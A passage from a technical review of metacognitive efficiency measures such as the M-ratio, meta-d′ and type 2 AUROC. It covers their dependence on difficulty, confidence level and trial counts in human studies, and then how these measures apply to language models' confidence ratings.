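| Type 2 AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Meta-d′ − d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Gamma ÷ predicted gamma | −0.11 | 0.001 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removes most of the effect of difficulty but slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d′ overcorrects more, and Rahnev advises against it, although *How to measure metacognition* recommended it as one of two remedies for unstable ratios.

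Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, had already found the same pattern in a larger part of the Confidence Database. Because d′ is the denominator of the M-ratio, overestimating a person's d′ by chance makes their M-ratio too low, so the two will seem negatively related even if they aren't. To avoid this, Guggenmos calculated d′ from one half of each person's trials and the M-ratio from the other. The M-ratio still fell as d′ rose, with a regression coefficient of −0.08, compared with −0.17 for the difference measure. Taking the logarithm of the M-ratio removed the trend in the main analysis (0.01), though a weak negative correlation remained when Guggenmos pooled all participants. The hierarchical Bayesian version did worse than the plain ratio, at −0.19.

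Simulations suggest why this happens. Guggenmos gave each simulated observer a fixed amount of noise in its confidence and varied only the task's difficulty. The M-ratio stayed at 1 for observers with almost no such noise and at 0 for those that rated at random. For those in between, which presumably includes most people, it dropped towards 0 as performance approached chance and declined slowly once d′ passed about 2.

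Skill and self-knowledge may also really be related, for example because people who are good at a task monitor themselves better. Guggenmos accepts this possibility but puts the burden of proof on those who claim the measure is independent of performance. This explanation applies less well to Rahnev's comparison in the dataset where the same 20 people saw all the difficulty levels, since differences in talent between people can't explain a change within one person.

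### Dependence on overall confidence

The M-ratio is also supposed to stay the same when someone simply gives high ratings more freely. Shekhar and Rahnev (2021), in *The Nature of Metacognitive Inefficiency in Perceptual Decision Making*, tested this by converting the same four-point ratings into "high" and "low" with different cutoffs. Counting only 4 as high mimics a cautious rater, and counting 2, 3 and 4 as high mimics a liberal one. The cautious version gave lower scores on all four measures they tried, including the M-ratio. They concluded that people's confidence criteria are unsteady, most of all those for high ratings. Meta-noise is their estimate of how unsteady the criteria are.

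Two-level scales can produce this result artificially, because some combinations of answer and rating end up with few or no trials. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2021), in *Examining the robustness of the relationship between metacognitive efficiency and metacognitive bias*, therefore devised a gentler recoding. A four-point scale becomes a three-point scale in two ways:

- ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 become 1, 1, 2, 3 (lower overall confidence)
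- ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 become 1, 2, 3, 3 (higher overall confidence)

The second version gave a higher M-ratio in all three tasks analysed, with effect sizes of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.14. People who were more confident on average tended to have higher M-ratios, but the correlations were weak (0.13, 0.16 and 0.02). Rahnev used the same recoding in 2025 and got the 0.27 in the table.

The effect therefore seems real but small, and the obvious alternatives show it too. The type 2 AUROC depended on overall confidence more than the M-ratio did, although *The future of metacognition research* (2024) calls the AUROC a "bias-free summary". That description fits a complete ROC curve, but a scale with four or six ratings gives only a few points on the curve. Meta-noise appeared independent of both difficulty and confidence when Shekhar and Rahnev introduced it, but Rahnev's later tests found that it depended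 modestly on each.

Changes in response bias had no clear effect on any of the 17 measures. Rahnev had only one suitable dataset, with ten people, and treats this result as preliminary.

### Reliability within a session and across days

Rahnev measured reliability in two ways. Split-half reliability is the correlation between people's scores on odd and even trials. Test-retest reliability compares their scores on different days, using the intraclass correlation. The intraclass correlation is 1 if each person's score stays the same from day to day, and near 0 if one person's scores on different days are no more alike than two different people's scores.

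| Trials per score | Split-half, average of 17 measures | Test-retest, M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The M-ratio's test-retest reliability never reached 0.5, the level below which Rahnev considers reliability poor. With 400 trials, meta-d′ reached 0.71 and the type 2 AUROC 0.73, but much of this may be due to d′, which was itself stable at 0.84. Average confidence was the most stable measure, above 0.86 even with 50 trials. So people's general level of confidence and, to a large extent, their skill at the task stayed the same from day to day, while their measured efficiency shifted.

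The split-half reliabilities seem too high compared with the test-retest ones. The M-ratio's split-half reliability was 0.85 with 100 trials, which leaves little noise for extra trials to remove. If that figure were accurate, going from 100 to 400 trials should have raised the M-ratio's test-retest reliability by about an eighth, but the actual figure nearly doubled. The two sets of figures don't cover exactly the same datasets, which may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, 100 trials probably leave more noise in the M-ratio than the split-half result implies.

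Guggenmos similarly found that, across many studies, the correlation between two halves of a person's data was 0.6 or lower when each half had fewer than 400 trials, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and about 0.85 with 600 to 800. Guggenmos calls this test-retest reliability, but both halves came from the same data. Rahnev attributes the lower figures to studies that mixed several conditions. In Guggenmos's simulations, reliability also depended on accuracy. With 400 to 600 trials, it was about 0.8 when observers were right 80% of the time and about 0.4 when they were right 60% of the time.

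Scores that look impossible are also more common when each person completes fewer trials. Among people with at least 400 trials, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, the figures were 4% and 10%.

The M-ratio was much more reliable in studies where people gave their answer and their confidence in a single response (average reliability 0.83) than in studies where they gave their confidence separately (0.51). This is a comparison between studies rather than an experiment, but the difference remained when Guggenmos controlled for the number of trials, accuracy and other features.

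The evidence on stability across days is thin. Rahnev's figures come from 70 people doing one letter-counting task online, although an earlier study of 25 people also found low test-retest values for the M-ratio. *Measurement of metacognition of emotional dimensions* (2026) used a different kind of task and had only 29 people. It reports test-retest values for the type 2 AUROC of 0.48 (uncertainty range 0.14 to 0.72) for judgments of how pleasant an emotion was and 0.59 (0.29 to 0.78) for judgments of how intense it was.

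Low test-retest reliability is a serious problem for psychologists who want to link people's M-ratios to their brain structure or psychiatric symptoms. It matters less for comparing two conditions in the same people, because reliability also depends on how much people differ from each other. Even a precise measure will have low reliability in a group of people who are very similar.

### Whether the M-ratio should remain the default

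Rahnev replies that critics rarely run the same tests on the alternatives. In the 2025 comparison, no measure clearly beat the M-ratio. Meta-noise and the ratio versions of gamma and phi did about as well, and Rahnev judged every other measure worse in at least one important respect. He recommends keeping the M-ratio as a default but reporting other measures beside it, especially meta-noise, which shifts in the opposite direction from the M-ratio when overall confidence changes. He expects measures based on explicit models of confidence to replace the M-ratio eventually.

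A more basic objection is that the M-ratio (meta-d′/d′) comes from a model that describes people badly. In the 2026 conference talk *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, Rausch compared that model with ten others on 13 experiments. In every experiment, at least one of the others fitted better. The best model varied with the task. When people judged the tilt of briefly shown patterns, it was one in which confidence depends on both the evidence behind the decision and how clearly they saw the stimulus. When they judged which display had more dots, the evidence behind the decision was enough to explain confidence. Rausch concludes that the field's reliance on meta-d′/d′ is "misplaced".

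Rausch and Rahnev can both be right, because Rausch tests the measure's assumptions and Rahnev tests how it behaves. A score from an imperfect model can still fall when confidence judgments get worse and stay nearly level when the task gets easier, which is enough to compare two conditions. But an M-ratio of 0.7 can be read as a 30% loss of evidence only if the model is roughly true, and Rahnev also warns against this kind of reading.

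Information-based measures such as Dayan's meta-𝓘 do not rely on the bell curves, but they were not among the 17 measures Rahnev tested. *Comparing M-Ratio to Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition*, a 2026 conference abstract by Knecht, Franz and Meyen, proposes to run them through the same tests. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the advantage of these measures over the M-ratio is theoretical.

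### Applying these lessons to language models

Collecting enough trials is much easier with language models than with people, few of whom would sit through 10,000. If precision keeps growing with the square root of the number of trials, the 2% corruption that moved scores by about one standard deviation with 400 trials would move them by about five standard deviations with 10,000. The questions do need to be different, because if a researcher asks 200 questions 50 times each, the result may still depend heavily on which 200 the researcher chose.

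The harder problem is deciding what counts as one subject. Even the same person's M-ratio may change a good deal from one day to the next. A language model might behave like a different subject when a researcher rewords the prompt, changes the sampling temperature (which controls how random its answers are) or moves to a new version. Twenty thousand trials with one prompt give a precise score for that prompt, but the margin of error doesn't show how much the score would change with another. The small Qwen models tested by Ghosh and colleagues already give reason for concern, because their ratings were poorly correlated when the confidence format changed.

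Researchers can check stability directly by scoring several models under several prompts and settings and calculating the same intraclass correlation. A high value would mean that the models differ from each other more than each one varies with its prompt. The conditions should include both giving confidence with the answer and giving it in a later message, because this difference seemed to matter a lot in people. Steady average confidence would not show that a model's M-ratio is stable, because people's average confidence also stayed steady while their M-ratios shifted.

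Some models may not produce usable data. Rahnev excluded anyone with accuracy below 60% or above 95%, and anyone who gave the same confidence rating on more than 85% of trials, because their scores can be unstable. As a group, the Qwen models would fail the rule about repeated ratings if a researcher grouped all ratings of 90 or more into one level. Strong models can also exceed the 95% accuracy limit unless the questions are hard enough.

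The remaining biases matter most when researchers compare models. A newer model is usually better at the task, which may lower its M-ratio slightly, and further training may make it more confident overall, which may raise the ratio. These effects may not be the same size in models as in people, but a small difference in M-ratio between two models that differ in both accuracy and confidence is weak evidence about their self-knowledge. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing questions that both models answer correctly about equally often, and by recoding the ratings as Xue and colleagues did to check whether the difference remains.

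## Experiments in which models answer two-choice questions and rate their confidence

Researchers can calculate a true d′ from a task with two possible answers, so they can compute an M-ratio for a language model much as they would for a person. Servajean and Servajean computed M-ratios for OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Newer versions have since replaced all three models.

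### Three judgments about sentences

The models judged English sentences in three type 1 tasks:

- sentiment: is this sentence or phrase positive or negative?
- spoken or written: did this sentence come from speech or from a text?
- missing word: has someone deleted a "the" from this sentence?

For each prompt, the model had to give an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Each sentence appeared in a new conversation, so the models could not learn from earlier trials. Each model judged 20,000 sentences for sentiment and 10,000 for each of the other tasks.

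| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | Type 2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Spoken or written | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Spoken or written | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Spoken or written | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
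| Missing word | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Missing word | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing word | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are clearly between 0 and 1. The models' confidence ratings carried information about their errors, but less than an ideal observer's ratings would have carried given the same evidence.

With this many trials, even trivial differences become statistically significant, so Servajean and Servajean also checked the size of each difference, treating gaps of less than about 5% between M-ratios as negligible. Only three differences between models on the same task clearly passed this test. GPT-5 and Mistral both had higher M-ratios than DeepSeek on the sentiment task, and GPT-5 also had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek on the spoken-or-written task. GPT-5 ran with its default amount of reasoning and DeepSeek with its reasoning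 mode off, so the differences between those two may partly reflect how long each could reason before giving a rating.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek had similar M-ratios across all three tasks, but Mistral's fell from 0.90 on sentiment to 0.69 on missing words. Mistral's M-ratio on sentiment was about the same as GPT-5's, so testing only that task would have missed the drop.

Some of the shortfall from 1 may come from flaws in the human sentiment labels. A d′ of 3.24 corresponds to an accuracy of about 95%, so if 1% of the labels were wrong or debatable, they would account for about a fifth of the apparent errors. A model that confidently gave the right answer for a mislabeled sentence would be marked as confident and wrong, which would lower its measured self-knowledge.

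Using two-choice questions doesn't guarantee a meaningful d′. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether they had generated a word pair themselves or received it from outside. Every model recognised all of its own pairs, which fixed the hit rate near its maximum. As a result, d′ differed between models only because their false-alarm rates differed, and the paper warns against interpreting these differences in d′ as differences in sensitivity.

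### Where the type 2 AUROC and the M-ratio disagree

The sentence experiments were mainly intended to show what goes wrong when researchers use the type 2 AUROC without correcting for ability. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the rank correlation with d′ was 0.9 for the AUROC and 0.45 for the M-ratio. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.87 on sentiment and 0.73 on spoken or written. Its M-ratio was almost the same on both tasks, so the lower AUROC does not indicate a large loss of self-knowledge. The second task was harder, and GPT-5 had less evidence to base its confidence on.

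AUROC and M-ratio can rank models in opposite orders. Servajean and Servajean compare DeepSeek on the sentiment task with Mistral on the spoken-or-written task. DeepSeek has the higher AUROC (0.80 against 0.67), but Mistral has the higher M-ratio (0.77 against 0.69).

Mistral's advantage in M-ratio in this example could be smaller than the 5% they treat as negligible, since a rough calculation from the published intervals puts it anywhere between 1% and 22%. In a clearer case from their results, DeepSeek on the sentiment task has a higher AUROC than GPT-5 on the spoken-or-written task (0.80 against 0.73) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.87). The intervals don't overlap on either measure.

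The AUROC depends on how many confidence ratings a model uses, as well as on its ability. GPT-5's meta-d′ on the spoken-or-written task was 2.0. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2.0 would have an AUROC of about 0.80 if it rated its confidence on a fine scale, but GPT-5's was 0.73. The models used the full five-point scale only on the sentiment task, and Mistral mostly used two ratings on the others. Using fewer ratings produces more ties, which pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Meta-d′ allows for this because it compares the model with an ideal observer limited to the same ratings.

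When the models did the same task, AUROC and M-ratio largely agreed on how they compared. This was true even for missing words, where GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of the others, because GPT-5 also had the highest M-ratio. The AUROC is therefore a reasonable guide for choosing between similarly able models for one job.

### Whether one body of evidence produces both answer and confidence

The M-ratio compares a model with an observer that bases its answer and its confidence on the same noisy evidence. It isn't obvious that language models have anything like this noisy evidence. People respond differently to the same faint image on different trials, but a model without random sampling always gives the same output for the same input.

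Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, got around this by making many different images of equal difficulty. In one task, the model chose which of two patches had the higher contrast, while the researchers varied irrelevant details such as the patches' exact positions. These variations shifted the model's internal evidence from image to image, much as noise does in people.

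They measured confidence from the logits, the raw scores a model gives to its possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. The bigger the gap between the scores for the two answers, the more strongly the model favours one of them. If this gap reflects the evidence in the way signal detection theory assumes, two things should follow:

- Among equally difficult images, the model should be right more often when the gap is larger.
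- As images get easier, the gap should grow on correct answers but shrink on errors.

The second, stricter prediction is that errors on easy images should come with low confidence. On an easy image, the evidence usually falls far on the correct side of the criterion. An error happens only when noise pushes the evidence to the wrong side, and it will rarely go far past the criterion.

Both predictions held for Qwen 2.5 7B on contrast, size and shape. On the contrast task, as the images got easier, the gap rose steeply when the model was right (slope 8.08) and fell when it was wrong (slope −1.11). Two Gemma models and Gemini Flash 3 behaved similarly, except that Gemma 3's gap stayed flat on contrast when it was wrong. The predictions also held when Qwen and Gemma 3 judged which of two cities has more people. Qwen was right on only 61.8% of these pairs, so the result doesn't depend on the task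 being easy.

When Qwen and Gemini answered questions about blurred scenes containing several objects, a larger gap still predicted a correct answer, but confidence on errors no longer fell as the images got clearer. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this doesn't refute the theory, because nobody knows how blur affects the evidence a model uses for such questions. The result does mean that the best support for the theory comes from simple judgments.

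These results concern the scores behind an answer, not what a model states about it. They suggest that good information about accuracy is available when a model chooses between two options. The models tested by Servajean and Servajean may have had similar information and lost some of it when converting it to a rating from 1 to 5. Finding out would require testing different models and tasks together.

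*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar design to reported confidence. A medical model reads invented case descriptions and decides whether a patient's cognitive problems come from Alzheimer-type disease or depression. The researchers vary how strongly the evidence favours one diagnosis, and make some information conflicting or leave it out, to see whether the model's confidence changes with the evidence. Designs like this could apply the theory to more realistic decisions while still letting researchers control the evidence.

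### Turning multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones

Most tests for language models have four or more options, so they don't provide a d′. *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) solves this by pairing the correct option with each wrong one and presenting each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second option. A four-option question becomes six two-choice questions.

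Their measure, which they call DMC, divides d*, their version of meta-d′, by d̂, the ordinary d′ for the model's answers:

DMC = d* ÷ d̂

Liu and colleagues call DMC closely analogous to the M-ratio, but the fitting differs in three ways. DMC minimises the squared differences between observed and predicted ratings instead of maximising their likelihood. It keeps the criterion c fixed, where Maniscalco and Lau keep c ÷ d′ fixed. It also requires accuracy to rise with every step in confidence. The two measures should therefore roughly agree, but their values may not be equal.

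Wang, Wu and colleagues tested LLaMA2-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight datasets covering mathematics, common sense, logic and dates, medicine and business ethics. The averages depended heavily on how they obtained the confidence:

| Source of confidence | LLaMA2-70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model states its confidence | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Model lists several candidate answers with confidence | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
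| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

GPT-4 did best and LLaMA2 did worst in every row. But changing the method improved GPT-3.5's results far more than switching to GPT-4 did, and GPT-3.5 with candidate answers did better than GPT-4 with plain statements of confidence. In the bottom row, the researcher calculates the agreement and the model never states it, so that row isn't self-report.

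Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that DMC separates self-knowledge from ability because it barely changed between datasets. For GPT-3.5's plain statements, they report a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.009 for DMC and 0.73 for the AUROC. Both figures are hard to accept. Eight AUROCs between 0.5 and 1 can't have a coefficient of variation above about 0.4, so 0.73 would require some of them to be far below chance.

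The DMC scores have the opposite problem, because they vary less than chance alone should make them. They ranged only from 0.319 to 0.328 across the eight datasets, even though two of these, on business ethics and global facts, have only about 100 original questions each. By comparison, Servajean and Servajean had 10,000 trials for each estimate on the spoken-or-written task, and their 95% intervals still extended about 0.06 on either side. Something in the fitting procedure could be keeping the DMC estimates close together. Pairing options is still a useful idea, but a researcher who adopts it should check the results with standard meta-d′ software.

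GPT-4's 0.36 and GPT-5's 0.86 were measured with different questions, rating scales and fitting methods, so they don't show that self-knowledge has more than doubled. Wang, Wu and colleagues also grouped continuous confidence values into bins. If the bins are equally wide, a model that states only values between 85 and 100 may get the same rating for nearly every answer.

### How the confidence scale affects the result

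Models tend to state only a few confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95, and was right on 85% of those questions.

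To see whether the scale itself was responsible, Dai and Wang changed the number of levels and added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B:

| Scale | M-ratio, average of seven models | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

Every model scored highest on the 0–20 confidence scale. GPT-5.2 scored 0.03 higher on it than on the 0–100 scale in every variation tested with general-knowledge questions, including more random sampling and reversed labels for the ends of the scale.

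The models did worse with less familiar confidence scales. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, GPT-5.2's ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43. On a scale from 3 to 38, more than half of every model's ratings were still multiples of five, and Qwen3-30B gave a number well outside the permitted range 21% of the time. Dai and Wang suggest that models favour round numbers because they are common in training data.

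Dai and Wang's M-ratios don't measure the same thing as Servajean and Servajean's. The questions were multiple-choice or open-ended mathematics problems, so there was no two-choice d′ to divide meta-d′ by. Dai and Wang instead calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from how often right and wrong answers received confidence above a threshold. Cacioli points out that calculating both numbers from the same table of confidence and correctness forces their ratio towards 1. Dai and Wang's ratios are often well below 1, presumably because the two calculations use different thresholds, but they still don't measure metacognitive efficiency.

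In their results, LLaMA-4-Maverick's meta-d′ fell from 1.65 to 1.55 when it moved from the 0–100 scale to 0–10, but its M-ratio rose from 0.82 to 0.85. M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, so d′ must also have fallen, from about 2.0 to about 1.8. Yet the model's accuracy was 76% on both scales, and a true d′, which depends on the answers, shouldn't drop by a tenth when accuracy stays the same.

The thresholds could also create a scale effect by themselves. Dai and Wang count a rating as high if it is more than 90% of the way up the scale, or 95% in a second analysis. Under the 90% rule, a model that always gave a rating of 95 would have high confidence on the 0–100 scale but low confidence on the 60–100 scale, where 95 is only 87.5% of the way up. On the 0–10 scale, only a 10 counts as high. Measures based on a single threshold can change when the threshold moves, even if the evidence behind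 the ratings stays the same, as type 2 d′ did for the first two hypothetical models. Dai and Wang leave an analysis that uses the whole range of ratings to future work.

The bunching doesn't depend on any of these calculations. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's ratings had an entropy of 1.48 bits on the 0–100 scale and 2.85 bits on the 0–20 scale, so the model spread its ratings over more levels on the scale that offered fewer. The 0–20 scale also gave the lowest calibration error for all six main models. It is a sensible choice for collecting ratings, though its benefit to metacognitive efficiency is unproven.

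### Whether the result belongs to the model or to the question

Models can stay in the same order even when their ratios change with the confidence scale. Dai and Wang's six main models ranked in the same order on all five scales that started at 0. The best and worst models' ratios differed by about 0.3, while switching from a 0–100 scale to a 0–20 scale changed each model's ratio by at most 0.07. So whatever these ratios measure, part of it is a property of the model rather than of the scale.

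*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two tests of the same 20 models that use different kinds of report. In one, the model answers a question and then decides whether to keep or withdraw its answer. In the other, it answers four-choice questions from MMLU, a large test of academic and professional knowledge, and states its confidence from 0 to 100. The rank correlation between the models' AUROCs on the two tests was 0.00.

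DeepSeek-R1, for example, withdrew 95% of its correct answers on the first test but had a respectable AUROC of 0.77 on the second. Three Gemma 3 models showed the opposite pattern, with usable keep-or-withdraw decisions but nearly uninformative stated confidence. The two tests differed in both their questions and the type of report, so it isn't clear which difference caused the disagreement. A fair test would give the same two-choice questions to several models and change only how they report confidence.

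For now, an M-ratio is best treated as a result for a model on a particular task with a particular prompt and scale. The evidence supports saying that GPT-5 had an M-ratio of 0.86 on sentiment with a five-point scale, but not that it has an M-ratio of 0.86 in general, even though its scores on the other two sentence tasks were similar. All of these ratings also measured confidence in quick judgments the model had already made, and a model that can tell when it has misread a sentence may still be unable to predict whether it can finish a long programming job.

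### Results from newer models

The *Atlas* is the closest to a follow-up on newer models, though its four-choice questions allow only an AUROC, not an M-ratio. It covers 33 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.81. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 scored 0.65, while two smaller open-weight models from OpenAI scored about 0.80.

Cacioli also shows how to examine an improvement in AUROC when there is no d′ to correct for ability. The method starts with questions that an older model got wrong with confidence of at least 70, and looks at what its successor does with them:

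| Older and newer model | AUROC | Errors the newer model fixed | Change in confidence on remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 to 0.77 | 83% of 321 | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 35% of 80 | −7.9 points |

Gemma's AUROC rose mainly because the new model stopped making most of those confident mistakes, but it rated its confidence almost as high on the ones it still made. Opus 4.5 fixed fewer errors but gave noticeably lower confidence ratings on the rest, which is better evidence of improved self-monitoring. Opus 4.7 answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.5, but its confidence ratings were no lower on the errors they shared.

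Mistakes in data processing can also produce apparent differences. The first version of the *Atlas* reported that GPT-oss-120B, one of OpenAI's downloadable models, had an AUROC of only 0.53. Cacioli later found that the software had filled in 980 of the model's 1,500 confidence ratings, inserting a value of 50 whenever it failed to find a rating in the response. On the 518 questions with usable answers and genuine ratings, the model's AUROC was 0.80, among the highest in the study.

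## Analyses of confidence in open-ended answers

Most requests to a language model are open-ended, which creates two problems for measuring self-knowledge. A free answer isn't a choice between two alternatives, so d′ can't be computed from it. Someone also has to decide whether the answer means the same as the one in the answer key. Both problems affect *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, in which Cacioli analysed free answers from four models. The second version of the paper replaced the first version's measure, and the main finding about the models reversed.

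### The experiment

Cacioli tested four downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Base, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is the Base model further trained to follow instructions. The models answered 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google. Each model answered every question at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, giving 224,000 answers.

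The models never stated how confident they were. Cacioli used token-probability confidence, averaged over the L tokens of each answer:

confidence = (1 ÷ L) × Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens)

Dividing by L keeps answers from scoring lower simply because they contain more tokens. A program then marked an answer correct if its text exactly matched one of the listed names for the correct answer or was at least 85% similar to one.

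### Why the M-ratio fails without a two-choice task

In version 1, Cacioli reported M-ratios from 0.85 for Mistral to 1.05 for Gemma and Llama-3-8B-Base, and concluded that Mistral's confidence made the poorest use of its information. Cacioli withdrew all of these figures in version 2 because an M-ratio for free answers doesn't measure metacognitive efficiency.

When a model looks for bugs in programs, the researcher records whether each program had a bug, what the model answered and how confident it was. The researcher calculates d′ from the programs and answers, and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings. With open-ended answers, the researcher can record only whether the answer was correct and how confident the model was. The software still requires three inputs, so the researcher derives two of them from confidence. Confidence above the middle of the scale counts as one answer and confidence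 below it as the other, and the distance from the middle becomes the rating.

When d′ and meta-d′ are both computed from confidence, they describe the same ROC curve. Suppose a model's confidence follows a bell curve for its right answers and an equally wide one for its wrong answers, with the means one standard deviation apart. The middle cutoff gives a d′ of 1, and the cutoffs on either side give a meta-d′ of 1. If the means are two standard deviations apart, both values are 2. The M-ratio is 1 in both cases, even though the type 2 AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.92. The ratio differs from 1 only when the confidence distributions have a different shape, for example if one is wider.

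The z-ROC slope measures this difference in width. Here it is the standard deviation of confidence on wrong answers divided by that on right answers. These figures are for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1:

| Model | M-ratio (version 1) | z-ROC slope (version 2) | Normalised information (version 2) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.328 | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.276 | 54% |
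| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.143 | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 1.05 | 1.18 | 0.292 | 43% |

The rank correlation between the M-ratio and the slope is 0.95. Four models are too few for this to prove much by itself, but it matches the calculation's prediction.

The M-ratio could also be misleading about a model's weak subjects. For three of the four models, the subject with the highest M-ratio in version 1 had the lowest normalised information in version 2, even though the answers and marking were the same. Gemma's M-ratio was highest in geography, at 1.51, but its confidence removed only 6.5% of the uncertainty about whether its geography answers were correct.

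An experiment on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, found similar instability. A compressed version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a more precise one answered the same 3,000 questions, and their M-ratios across four subjects were uncorrelated. Arts and literature had the lowest M-ratio (0.61) in one version and the highest (1.54) in the other, while the order of the subjects by type 2 AUROC was the same in both. Training aimed at a subject with a low M-ratio also failed to raise meta-d′. The paper attributes the change in M-ratios to the measure's correction for ability, but still describes it as a change in metacognitive efficiency. Dai and Wang, too, still report M-ratios of this kind.

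### What relabelling can still measure

Some researchers defend relabelling free answers as "correct" and "incorrect" for a more modest purpose. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) accepts that meta-d′ requires a two-choice task, but argues that type 2 d′ suits open-ended questions. The model says yes or no when asked whether it knows the answer to a question, and also answers the question itself:

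type 2 d′ = z(share of "yes" when its answer is right) − z(share of "yes" when its answer is wrong)

If a model says yes to 90% of the questions it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, its type 2 d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. This measures how well the "yes" separates right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't measure efficiency, because it isn't divided by a d′ for the task. But type 2 d′ can change when only the model's threshold for saying yes drops, as it did for the first two hypothetical models. It is therefore safer to use several confidence levels and a full ROC curve than a single yes-or-no question.

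Researchers can also rewrite open questions as multiple-choice questions. Servajean and Servajean recommend meta-d′ "whenever possible", and a two-choice version of each question would allow it. But the options may make the task much easier. When Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gave 2,000 TriviaQA questions four options each, Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 97.5% right. That leaves few errors to distinguish from correct answers by confidence.

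*LLMs as Signal Detectors*, a companion study, relabels the 168,000 answers from the two Llama models and Mistral. Its z-ROC slopes were below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, which would mean that confidence varies more among right answers than among wrong ones. Cacioli compares this to human recognition memory, where slopes are typically about 0.80. People remember some things vividly and others faintly, and a model might similarly know some facts well and others slightly.

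However, the slopes depend heavily on how the researcher groups the confidence values. For Llama-3-8B-Base on TriviaQA at a temperature of 1, the companion study reports a slope of 0.78 with 20 equal-width bins. Version 2 of the main paper reports 1.18 for the same model, questions and temperature, with eight bins holding roughly equal numbers of answers. The first slope implies that right answers are more variable than wrong ones, and the second implies the opposite.

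Mistral's AUROC differs too, at 0.71 in the companion study and 0.86 in version 2. Equal-width bins probably put most of Mistral's answers into a few bins, and the resulting ties pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Anyone who relabels answers should check that the result holds with different bins.

Another experiment in the companion study shows a limit of token-probability confidence. Cacioli measured the probability the models assigned to answers they hadn't written. Correct answers from the answer key were generally no more probable than the models' own wrong answers. But they were far more probable than randomly chosen wrong answers, by 1.7 to 3.4 standard deviations, so the models did have information about which answers were true. Their own mistakes received high probabilities partly because they used wording the models tend to produce, so this kind of confidence reflects both knowledge and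 fluency.

### How the result reversed in version 2

Version 2 replaced the M-ratio with normalised information, the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes. Mistral went from last place to first, and Gemma from joint first to last. On TriviaQA, the new ranking was the exact reverse of the accuracy ranking. On Natural Questions, Mistral again came first and Gemma last, but the two Llama models swapped places. The least accurate model seemed to have the most informative confidence, but Cacioli warns that a pattern across four models is weak evidence.

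Cacioli also offered an explanation that does not involve self-monitoring. A weak model makes many obvious errors, which tend to come with low confidence, while a stronger model's remaining errors are more often near misses, which are harder to detect.

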